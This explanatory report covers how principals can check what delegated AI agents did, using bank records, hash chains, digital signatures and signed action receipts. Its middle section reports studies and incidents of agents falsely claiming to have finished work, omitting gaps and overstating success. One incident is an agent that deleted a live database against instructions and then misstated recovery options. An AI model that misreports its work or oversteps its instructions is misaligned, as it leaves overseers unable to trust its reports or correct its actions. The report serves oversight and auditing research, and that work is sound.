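# Verifying what a delegated AI agent did: receipts, platform records and trust

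## What a principal needs to find out after an agent has acted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and other software carries it out, such as by sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. People and companies now give such agents whole tasks. The first account of how a task went is usually a self-report, a closing message written by the same model that did the work, and models sometimes misreport their own work. Checking the self-report means comparing it with other evidence, such as signed records of individual actions, the logs and account states of the services the agent used, and direct inspection of whatever the agent was supposed to change.

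The methods come mostly from two established fields, financial auditing and computer security. Auditors have long checked a company's statements against third-party documents, and security researchers have developed logs that make later edits detectable. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that both methods are harder to apply to agents, because an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log and the agent often records its own approvals.

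Each party to a delegated task sees a different part of it. The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The *operator* runs the agent's software and infrastructure, and may be the principal or a firm that sells the agent as a service. A language model only produces text, so the operator connects it to a *runtime*, a program that reads and carries out the model's requests for tool calls. A call then reaches a *receiving service*, such as a bank, mail server or code host. Another company, the model's vendor, often hosts the model.

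An invented example gives these roles something to do. A company tells an agent to pay 40 supplier invoices, together worth $86,000, from its account at an American bank. A software firm operates the agent and rents the model from a vendor. Later the agent reports: "All 40 paid." (The company, the invoices and the total are all made up.)

### From instruction to settled transfer

Suppose the payments travel by ACH (Automated Clearing House), the American network for batch bank transfers. According to *How ACH Payments Work* by Nacha, which governs the network, the payer's bank bundles payments into a file and sends it to one of two central clearing facilities, the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House. That facility sorts the payments and passes each to the payee's bank, which credits the payee's account.

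To make a payment, the runtime gives the model the company's instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns a structured request that specifies the amount, the account and the invoice. The runtime applies any rules and approval steps the operator has set up, then calls the bank. *Sending an ACH Transfer*, a guide from the banking platform Increase, describes the next steps. The platform immediately creates a pending transaction that holds the full amount, submits the transfer to the Federal Reserve, and records the acknowledgement, which usually arrives within fifteen minutes. The money then moves between the two banks at settlement, which happens at fixed times of day. Nacha estimates that 80% of ACH payments settle within one banking day.

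Every one of these steps can leave a record.

| Step | Possible record | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The company gives the instruction | The message and the list of 40 invoices | The company, if it keeps its own copy; the operator holds another |
| The model requests a payment | Log of the model's inputs and outputs | The model vendor |
| Someone approves | A click in the agent's chat window, or a permission on a separate server | The operator for the click; whoever runs the server for the permission |
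| The runtime calls the bank | Log entry or signed receipt | The operator, unless someone else signs |
| The bank accepts and submits the transfer | Transfer status, pending transaction, acknowledgement | The company's bank |
| The banks settle | Posted transaction | The company's bank and the clearing facility |
| The supplier gets the money, or its bank sends it back | Account statement, return entry | The supplier's bank |
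| The supplier closes the invoice | Entry in the supplier's books | The supplier |

The most important trust boundary is between the runtime and the bank. The operator controls nearly everything before that boundary. The model vendor's log is a limited exception. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) assumes that the vendor normally hosts and logs the model, while the runtime and tools run on machines the vendor cannot see into. In that case, the vendor could confirm that the model requested a payment but could not tell whether the runtime sent it.

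Records kept outside the operator's systems are independent of the operator, but they can lose track of who acted. If the agent logs in to the bank with a bookkeeper's password, the bank's log shows the bookkeeper. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that when an agent borrows a person's credentials, its actions and the person's look the same in every downstream log. Giving the agent a separate credential takes little effort, but both that credential and a reference linking payment to invoice have to be in place before the first payment. The ACH entry type that businesses commonly use to pay vendors has room for one extra record of payment information, as Nacha's *How ACH Works* explains, and an invoice number fits there.

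### Five questions inside "all 40 paid"

The agent's three words invite the company to treat several questions as one:

1. Did the agent attempt each payment?
2. Did each payment take effect?
3. Did someone with the authority to do so allow it?
4. Was it what the company wanted?
5. Did the agent do anything else?

The runtime's log or a receipt is the natural evidence of what the agent attempted, provided it holds enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits both the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. Similarly, a line reading "transfer created" with no amount or payee would prove some contact with the bank, but nobody could match it to a particular invoice.

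The bank's records are the place to check whether a payment took effect, but even they are incomplete. ACH runs on what the banking provider Increase calls "assumed success", in which the receiving bank never confirms that it has credited its customer. It may send a return, for instance because the account has closed. According to Increase, the normal window for returns is two business days for business accounts and 60 days for consumer accounts. *Notifications and states*, from the banking provider Column, reserves the status "completed" for transfers whose 60-day window has passed. So "paid" could mean that the bank accepted the request, that the money settled, or that the time for returning it has run out. An agent that writes its report a minute after its last call knows little more than that the bank accepted the request. Only the supplier or the supplier's bank can confirm that the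 money arrived.

To establish that an action was authorised, a principal needs a record of permission that predates the action and covers its details. *Five Primitives* observes that a rule giving an agent access to the payments system does not specify which payments it may make. A recorded "yes" is not always enough either. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation for one email, and the mail gateway logged its delivery, but the server that issues permissions had no record of a permission for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this email refutes the firm's claim. The confirmation came from the agent's own interface, so it shows only a click under somebody's account. For the invoices, the corresponding evidence would be a list of amounts and account numbers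 that someone at the company approved beforehand, in a system that the agent cannot write to.

A payment can pass all these tests and still be unwelcome, for example when a supplier sends the same invoice twice under two numbers and a manager approves the whole list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates proof that the holder of a key signed something from proof that a human understood and intended the specific effect. Cryptography reliably proves the signature, but proving intent remains an open problem because a person approves a goal and a model works out the actions by a process that leaves no cryptographic trace. The paper suggests narrowing the gap by asking a human again before consequential actions, or by formally proving that an action lies within the original instruction. Asking again helps with a duplicate only if the human notices it. The useful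 evidence here is ordinary paperwork, such as orders, delivery notes and contracts, along with the principal's own judgement.

Forty valid receipts cannot show that an agent made only 40 payments. Zhao and colleagues borrow a distinction from auditing standards between *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) and *completeness* (every event has a record). Suppose a company's agent makes 41 payments but logs only 40. The log would be the same if the agent had made only those 40, so no rule that uses only the log can tell the two cases apart. Zhao and colleagues prove from this that such a rule can never soundly confirm a claim about all of an agent's actions. The company needs a record that the agent does not write, such as the bank's full list of outgoing transfers. That list covers only one account at one bank. If the agent also emailed a supplier or edited the company's ledger, other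 services hold the traces of those actions.

Because the short report leaves so much open, it helps to rewrite it before looking at any evidence. Zhao and colleagues call a claim *auditable* when four things are fixed in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that can be obtained and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The agent's report could be rewritten as follows: "For each of the 40 invoices on the approved list, the bank's records show exactly one settled transfer, in the invoiced amount, to the supplier's account on file, with no return by the end of the second business day." (A supplier who banks with a consumer account would need the longer window.) This claim is supported only if all 40 invoices meet the description, and it is contradicted if a complete bank record shows no transfer for any one of them. If part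 of the record is missing and nothing else settles the matter, the verdict is "undecidable", and the checker names the missing piece. Zhao and colleagues built their cases for teaching and have not tested the method on a running agent, but rewriting the claim takes an hour at most and prevents the standard of proof from shifting once the results are in.

### Hashes, signatures and trees

A *cryptographic hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. A glossary entry from NIST, the American standards institute, compares the hash to a fingerprint of the file. With an approved function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share a hash, or work back from a hash to an input that yields it. Changing one digit of an account number changes the hash. A record can therefore contain the hash of an invoice instead of the invoice itself, and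 anyone who later obtains the invoice can recompute the hash and check whether the two match.

In a *digital signature*, as NIST defines it, the signer keeps a private key for signing and shares a matching public key for checking. Checking requires no secret, so an outsider can do it without the signer's help. But the check only ties the data to a key. Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Cryptographic Receipts*, a lesson for developers, warns that a system can sign a wrong answer as easily as a right one, and that linking the key to a particular person takes separate evidence.

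A *hash-based message authentication code*, or HMAC, does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, uses HMACs because they are fast. But since the gateway shares the users' keys, it could have produced any of their codes itself. NIST therefore says that such codes provide authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation. If the company and its operator disputed a payment, an HMAC would not show a court which of them had written the record.

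A *timestamp* inside a signed record is only the signer's statement of the time, and whoever holds the key can enter an earlier date when signing. A timestamping authority is an outside body that signs the record's hash along with the time on its own clock, which proves that the record existed by then. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that the parties must have agreed beforehand to trust that authority. Their system instead publishes its fingerprints on a public blockchain.

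To protect a sequence of records, one can put into each record a hash of the one before. In the notation of Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, the link for entry $e_j$ is

$$\ell_j = \mathrm{Hash}(e_j \,\|\, \ell_{j-1}),$$

where the bars mean "joined to". If someone alters, removes or moves an entry, its link changes and so does every later one, including the last, which a server has signed.

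Checking a chain means going through its records one by one, but a *Merkle tree* lets a checker verify a single record in fewer steps. To build a tree from 40 receipts, you hash each receipt, hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a receipt belongs to the set, its holder shows the receipt and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the root. The proof needs at most six hashes for 40 receipts and about fourteen for 10,000, which agrees with the 448-byte proofs (fourteen times 32 bytes) that Zhang (2026) measured at that size in *Right to History*. A related proof shows that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's.

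These tools can at most make a log *tamper-evident*, meaning that a checker can detect changes to it, not *tamper-proof*, meaning that nobody can change it. On synthetic agent workloads, the full system of Bindschaedler and colleagues caught every edit, deletion and reordering they tried, as well as every attempt to show different histories to different checkers, with no false alarms. But detection requires something to compare the log against. Zhang concedes that a person with administrator rights on the machine can stop the recorder, rewrite the stored log and build a fresh tree over it. The new tree would pass verification unless somebody elsewhere had kept the old root. Nor can a checker detect an action missing from the log because it was never recorded, which is why Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal.

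### Agent non-repudiation as the ideal

In security, *non-repudiation* means protection against someone who falsely denies having done something, to paraphrase one of the definitions under NIST's *non-repudiation*. Keita and Homan carry the idea over to agents, and their definition is a good statement of what a perfect record would achieve. First fix a designation, a rule that picks out the actions the agent must account for, such as tool calls, file writes and messages. For every executed action that the rule picks out, the record must contain an entry that binds together

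- the identity of the agent that performed it,
- its content, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time,
- its position in the order of the session.

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, later denies or alters any of these, a checker rejects the record and locates the altered entry. Keita and Homan also require the record to be complete, meaning that no designated action may take effect before its entry exists. Telling the agent to keep a log does not meet this requirement, since a bug or a dishonest operator could cause an action to go unrecorded. Keita and Homan's own tool places a recording hook where the agent calls its tools.

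If the designation is "every call to the bank", a record that met the definition would show which payments the agent attempted and whether it sent the bank any others. It would be less useful for the company's other questions. Each entry would include only the output observed at the time, which is the bank's acceptance, so it would not show that a payment was returned two days later. The record would show permission only if the designation included approvals, and it would not show what the company wanted. It would also cover only calls that pass through the hook, so if the agent started a second program with its own connection to the bank, that connection would have to pass through the hook too.

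The two demands are also hard to combine for a payment. An entry written before the call goes out cannot contain the bank's reply, so the system has to write the request first and add the reply later. If it crashes in between, the record shows an attempt with no result. The money may or may not have left the account, and the company can find out only by checking the bank's records.

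## How often agents misreport their own work

Agents' self-reports are not right often enough for the company with 40 invoices to skip most of its checking. The early evidence for this came from individual cases. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have taken actions it had not, such as running code when it had no tool to do so. In July 2025 a coding agent from the platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

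Cases like these cannot show how often agents misreport their work, and several research teams have since tried to measure it. A principal would most like to know how often a message such as "All 40 paid" is false. Most published figures measure something slightly different, which is how often an agent that has fallen short fails to say so. The two rates have different denominators, so an agent that rarely falls short could hide most of its failures and still be right nearly every time it says "done".

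### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The agents had to

- audit the security of a billing service (100 files),
- review the configuration of a cloud infrastructure (100 files),
- decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files),
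- vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files),
- plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519 files).

In each task the agent wrote a one-page brief, and the prompt asked it to explain how it had scoped its review. The tasks were feasible. No tools were broken, and every collection fitted into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models. The proprietary models ran in their vendors' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's program, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for the three code tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

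The researchers measured coverage from the tool calls alone. A file counted as touched once a tool's output contained at least one line that appears in no other file, whether the call came from the agent or a *subagent* (a helper that the agent gives part of the work). Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of files it had touched, and sorted the incomplete runs into three groups. In an *explicit overclaim*, the agent says it read files that it never opened, as if the invoice agent had paid 31 invoices and written "All 40 paid." In an *omission*, the agent makes no such false claim but doesn't mention the gap ("I worked through the invoice list"). In an *admission*, it discloses the gap ("31 paid, nine still open"). Smyth and colleagues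 call explicit overclaims and omissions *misleading*. Together, these made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs | Every file touched | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Admission | Misleading, as a share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
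| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
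| All | 1,140 | 366 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 80% |

A principal also wants to know how often an agent's claim to have read everything is false. On these tasks, 409 such claims were false and at most 366 could have been true, so at least 53% were false.

Some reports greatly overstated the work done. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other false claims would be hard to spot without the tool calls. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments service, wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample", and missed a defect in one of the 46 it had skipped. Grok-4.6, by contrast, seldom stated a falsehood, but 54 of its reports didn't mention that the work was incomplete, so a reader checking only for false statements would have accepted most of its incomplete work.

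Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes this misreporting. A grader who sees only a final report cannot tell finished work from a convincing account of it, and may even mark an agent down for disclosing a gap. They did not test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for o3, whose graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI's remedy was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and they still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Nobody has run the same models without the remedy, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

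### Missed defects and delegated reading

To see whether the unread files mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each task, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Runs with an explicit overclaim missed 58.2% of the defects, omission runs missed 42.0%, and runs that touched every file missed 32.4%.

Agents that admitted a gap missed the highest share of defects, 76.8%, partly because many admissions came from the proof task, whose defects were hard to find. So the misses come from not reading rather than from the false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim removes the reader's reason to look again.

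Because several subagents can get through more files than one agent, Smyth and colleagues tested whether using them helps. In 1,200 further runs with six models, they required subagents in half and forbade them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the runs that remained incomplete, the misleading share also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%.

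With subagents, 195 of 600 runs were incomplete, against 342 without, and misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. The higher rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs therefore doesn't show that delegation makes agents less honest. The runs that stay incomplete despite the extra help may also be unusual. A principal who requires subagents on similar tasks should expect fewer misleading reports overall, but should not count on the agent to disclose that a job is incomplete.

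### Whether the test is fair to the agents

The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also tuned the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. The tasks are therefore not a random sample of what people ask agents to do. Running the same task twenty times measures how much a model varies on that task, but it does not make up for having only five tasks. The 67.9% figure describes long, tedious reviews and should not be applied to simple requests such as renaming one file.

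Using a model as judge seems less worrying here than it might, partly because the judge was given the list of files the agent had read and only had to decide what the report claimed. It judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a run was an overclaim or an omission, which does not affect the misleading rate. Still, the judge could be consistently wrong, and it comes from Anthropic, which also made three of the tested models.

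"Misleading" seems a fair word for the explicit overclaims, because the agent made a false statement about its own actions after the prompt had specifically asked about them. OverclaimBench allows for selective reading, since a competent human reviewer might also search 500 documents for the important ones and open only those. It records an admission when an agent says it searched selectively, and it never counts reading only part of a file against the agent.

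Whether omissions count as misreporting is more debatable. In one case, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and traced various routes through the code. Every number in that statement was true, but the model had not opened 85 of the files. A careful reader might notice that compiling a file doesn't mean reading it. If only explicit overclaims count, the rate is 52.8% of incomplete runs and 35.9% of all runs. Grok-4.6's rate would then drop from 76% to 10%, while Claude Opus 5's would stay at 59%.

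The scoring is also too lenient in places. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs, and the scoring counted the run as complete although the model had received only 57% of the lines.

### Claims of success checked against a database

A payment or refund changes a record, which can be compared with the agent's claim. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, made this comparison for 9,876 *trajectories* (full records of an agent's run) from tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which agents change flights, handle returns and troubleshoot phones. A program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. If an agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way but the database contains no refund, Advani calls this *false success*.

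The agents came from eight model families and failed 1,730 of the tasks. Advani sorted these failures by matching phrases in the agent's last message. Phrases like "has been" or "successfully" marked a claim of success, phrases like "unable to process" marked an honest failure, and messages with both or neither were ambiguous. A human reviewed 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. This method classified 616 failures, or 36%, as false claims of success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. It tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

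The problem looks much smaller as a share of all success reports. The agents completed 8,146 tasks, and if they reported success on all of them, about 7% of their success reports were false (616 out of 8,762).

In Advani's study, false successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent can change the database, but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can catch them. But Advani cautions against reading the contrast as causal, since there is only one telecom domain and it contains 15 false successes. The telecom tasks also differ in that they involve repairing a service rather than booking or refunding something, and agents failed about half as often in them (11% of runs, against 22% in the other two domains).

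The phrase matching could also contribute to the gap, because its patterns include terms for refunds, reservations and orders but none for phone repairs. It probably does not explain most of the gap, since the telecom figure would reach only about 21% even if every ambiguous failure were a false success. If the customer's access does make the difference, the reason could simply be that a customer whose phone still does not work complains, so the agent learns of the failure before it signs off. To isolate the cause, someone would have to keep the tasks and the models fixed and change only whether the customer can check.

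Advani repeated the exercise on AppWorld, a test with simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. The agent ends each completed run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so the analysis didn't require phrase matching. The agent wrote "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure calls for more caution than the tau2-bench figures because the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) are all long superseded. Advani also excluded two of the four agent designs, because they always wrote "success" when they finished, and left out runs that ended with no entry.

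The two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those entries (71%) were false. This rate is higher than the 7% on tau2-bench mostly because these agents failed more often, and an agent that seldom finishes a job will usually be wrong when it says it has finished.

### False reports in everyday coding

Benchmarks don't show what happens when people use agents for their own work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model to find episodes of *misalignment*, defined as breakdowns visible in the log because the developer corrects the agent or objects. They found 16,118 episodes, and the agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them.

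That figure is a share of episodes. It amounts to roughly 3,640 of them, which could have occurred in at most 18% of sessions. But the count omits any false report that a developer believed, or noticed and fixed without mentioning it. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting rose as a share of episodes, but the number of episodes per developer message fell, so the study does not establish that false reports became more common. The rise was also not statistically significant within either editor-based or command-line sessions alone.

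In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in agents' work reports against session records, so they did not depend on developers' complaints. They sampled the reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that Tang and colleagues also used. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. One such claim among many was enough to count a report, so this does not mean that 37% of the jobs failed. Both studies use logs that developers made public, and a company's private use may look different.

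Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of them, though the agent had often done some real work too. In one session the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user did not get the change they were waiting for. The invoice agent would make a similar mistake if it took the bank's acceptance of 40 requests as proof that 40 suppliers had received their money.

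### What the vendors report

AI companies publish a *system card* with each major model to describe how they tested it, and these cards now cover false reports of completion. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes an evaluation in which the model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

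That is a large improvement, but Fable 5 also misled in 40% of all its OverclaimBench runs. In OverclaimBench, the model has to get through hundreds of files before it reports, whereas a model given a session to summarise has no work of its own to skip. OverclaimBench is probably the closer comparison for a long, repetitive job like paying 40 invoices, although nobody has run either test on payments.

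Other cards describe the problem in words. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. They also quote the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass a subagent's claims on to the user without verifying them. A principal whose agent delegates work may therefore be reading a second-hand report without knowing it.

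### Asking another model to check

A cheap check would be to hand the transcript to a second language model and ask whether the agent finished the job. Advani tried this with five models as judges. Each judge gave every run a score for how likely it was to be a false success, and Advani measured the scores by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Draw one false success and one real success at random, and call their scores $s_F$ and $s_R$. Then

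$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_F > s_R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_F = s_R).$$

This is the probability that the judge ranks the pair correctly, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

On tau2-bench, no judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt, even when given the full task specification. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani deleted the agent's closing message. That fits his explanation that judges take confident wording as a sign of completion. Three judges rated runs with assertive language as considerably more complete, regardless of what had actually happened.

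The best score on AppWorld was 0.54, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a perfect judge of completion could also score near 0.5. For this test, Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was "no" for both groups being compared, false successes and honest failures.

Simple trained classifiers did better. Advani trained them on labelled runs, using little more than counts of words and word pairs. On tau2-bench tasks that were absent from the training data they reached about 0.83 to 0.85. (They reached up to 0.95 on AppWorld, but again by separating false successes from honest failures, which anyone can do by reading the status field.)

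Advani also reports that human review of the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of false successes with the best classifier and 13% with the best judge. These two numbers are not comparable because the classifier and the judge were tested on samples with very different shares of false successes. That share is $b = pf/r$, where $f$ is the share of runs flagged, $p$ is the share of flags that are correct, and $r$ is the share of false successes caught. The paper gives $p$ as 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, so $b$ is about 7% in the classifier's sample and about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most about 22% of them. AUROC does not depend on $b$, so the classifier's lead on that measure stands.

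The classifiers worked well on model families they had not been trained on, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 on tau2-bench. They worked less well in new domains because they learn a domain's vocabulary. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, hardly better than the best judge. Adding 100 false successes and 100 honest failures from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back up to 0.83. At tau2-bench's rates, a company would need to check about 1,600 runs to collect 100 false successes, which is not feasible for a firm with 40 invoices.

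Newer judges with better instructions seem to do considerably better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the sampled work reports and the session records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. A second version, which checked each claim in the report against a list of typical misreports, found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. These results can't be compared directly with Advani's because they come from coding sessions rather than customer service, but they suggest that language models aren't bound to be poor at this task.

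Advani took the ground truth from a database, while Yang and colleagues' annotators judged it from the same session records that the detector read. A false claim that the records support would therefore pass both the annotators and the detector. If the invoice agent's transcript contained 40 acceptances from the bank, a careful judge might well approve "All 40 paid", even if one payment came back two days later or somebody had altered the transcript.

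## How to build and check a signed receipt

Anyone who can edit a transcript can mislead the judge who reads it. A receipt adds a signature to the record of each action, so nobody without the private key can change the record unnoticed. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) describes a receipt for an action that an agent attempted and its outcome. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a receipt for the decision to allow or deny an action. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals that individuals can post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a developer of internet standards, and neither is an adopted standard.

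### The receipt for one payment

Suppose the agent has just paid invoice INV-2291, for $1,840.50. The program that holds the signing key writes a record in JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values. In Sahu's format it could look like this (the values are invented, and the hashes, key and signature are cut short):

```json
{"step_id":"pay-002",
 "action_id":"bank.create_transfer",
 "params":{"invoice":"INV-2291","amount_cents":184050,
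           "payee_digest":"9c41...","decision":"allow",
           "policy_digest":"e07b...","transfer_id":"tr_5521",
           "bank_status":"pending"},
 "success":true,
 "ts_ms":1791295200000,
 "actor":{"agent":"invoice-agent","user":"m.ortiz"},
 "prev_hash":"51fd...",
 "public_key":"b2a6...",
 "signature":"07ce..."}
```

In the log itself, the whole record takes up a single line.

| Field | What it holds |
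|---|---|
| `step_id` | An identifier that no other record in the log uses |
| `action_id` | The kind of action, such as the name of the tool |
| `params` | The details: here the invoice, amount, payee, policy decision and the bank's reply |
| `success` | Whether the action succeeded |
| `ts_ms` | The time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, here 14:00 UTC on 6 October 2026 |
| `actor` | The agent and the user (optional) |
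| `prev_hash` | The SHA-256 hash of the previous line (absent from the first record) |
| `public_key` | The key for checking the signature, 32 bytes long |
| `signature` | The signature itself, 64 bytes long |

Sahu leaves the contents of `params` to whoever deploys the system, so the policy decision has no fixed place. Sahu's test records put a decision and a human approval into separate receipts. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents while they run, by contrast requires every receipt to include the matched policy and the reason for the decision, the human and service identities involved, any approver, and the result or error. A company that expects to check payments should agree on a similar list with its operator before the first payment. The list should include the bank's transfer number, because it identifies the matching entry in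 the bank's records.

The `success` field needs a definition too. In this example it can only mean that the bank accepted the request, because the runtime wrote the receipt before settlement.

The policy digest is a hash of the rules that applied when the system allowed the payment. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) presents a system that records such decisions for two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The system hashes the policy when it makes a decision and stores the hash before it lets the action proceed. Receipts issued later contain that stored hash rather than a new one, because the policy file may have changed since the decision. The company's policy could include the approved list of 40 invoices, which would tie each receipt to one version of the list.

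### Why the same record can have different bytes

A signature covers a particular sequence of bytes, but JSON allows many ways to write the same data:

```json
{"amount":1840.50,"invoice":"INV-2291"}
{"invoice": "INV-2291", "amount": 1840.5}
```

Most programs read these two lines as the same record, but their hashes differ, so a signature made over one is not valid for the other. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes how two systems can hash different bytes while their owners believe the hashes refer to the same event. The signer and the checker therefore need a *canonical form*, a set of rules that gives each record exactly one sequence of bytes.

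Farley uses the rules in Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. JCS removes the spaces between items, sorts the names, and writes numbers as JavaScript does, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. A sample receipt in Farley's draft gives an amount as 99.50, but the signed bytes would contain 99.5. If a program signed the text as written, every correct checker would reject the signature.

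Large numbers cause a worse problem, because JavaScript can't tell all neighbouring whole numbers apart above about nine quadrillion. If a receipt holds the account number 12345678901234567 as a number, JavaScript rounds it to 12345678901234568. It rounds 12345678901234569 to the same value, so somebody could change the last digit from 7 to 9 and a checker whose software rounds this way would still accept the signature. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long numbers as text in quotation marks, which also preserves any leading zeros. Sahu recommends text or whole numbers of a small unit, which is why the sample receipt gives the amount in cents.

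The order of the names can also differ between formats. Sahu keeps the outer fields in a fixed order that is not alphabetical, and sorts only the names inside `params`. A checker that applied JCS to the outer fields would put `action_id` before `step_id` and reject every genuine receipt. Sahu's format and JCS also sort names differently when they contain certain rare characters, such as emoji, but plain English names avoid this. *ZeroGate* (2026), a system for approving agents' actions, uses its own rules for sorting and writing values. According to its documentation, nobody has shown that these rules work as a standard across programming languages.

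A signer can avoid the need for a canonical form by converting the record into a fixed text encoding, then signing and sending that text, as the JSON Web Signature format does. The checker then verifies exactly what arrived, but a person must decode the record to read it.

Canonical form also cannot restore details that a program discarded earlier. Zhou's system first translates each agent's requests into a common format, and the translator for Codex joined a command's separate arguments with spaces. A command with the two arguments "INV-2291" and "urgent" would become identical to one with the single argument "INV-2291 urgent". Zhou found that such commands received the same hash, so even a valid signature could not show which one the agent had requested.

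### Signing the record and linking it to the last one

Ed25519 is a widely used digital signature scheme, and SHA-256 is a hash function with a 32-byte output. To add a payment to the log, the signer

1. hashes the last line of the log with SHA-256 and puts the result into `prev_hash`,
2. writes the fields from `step_id` to `prev_hash` in canonical form,
3. signs those bytes with Ed25519,
4. adds the public key and the signature, and appends the finished record as a new line.

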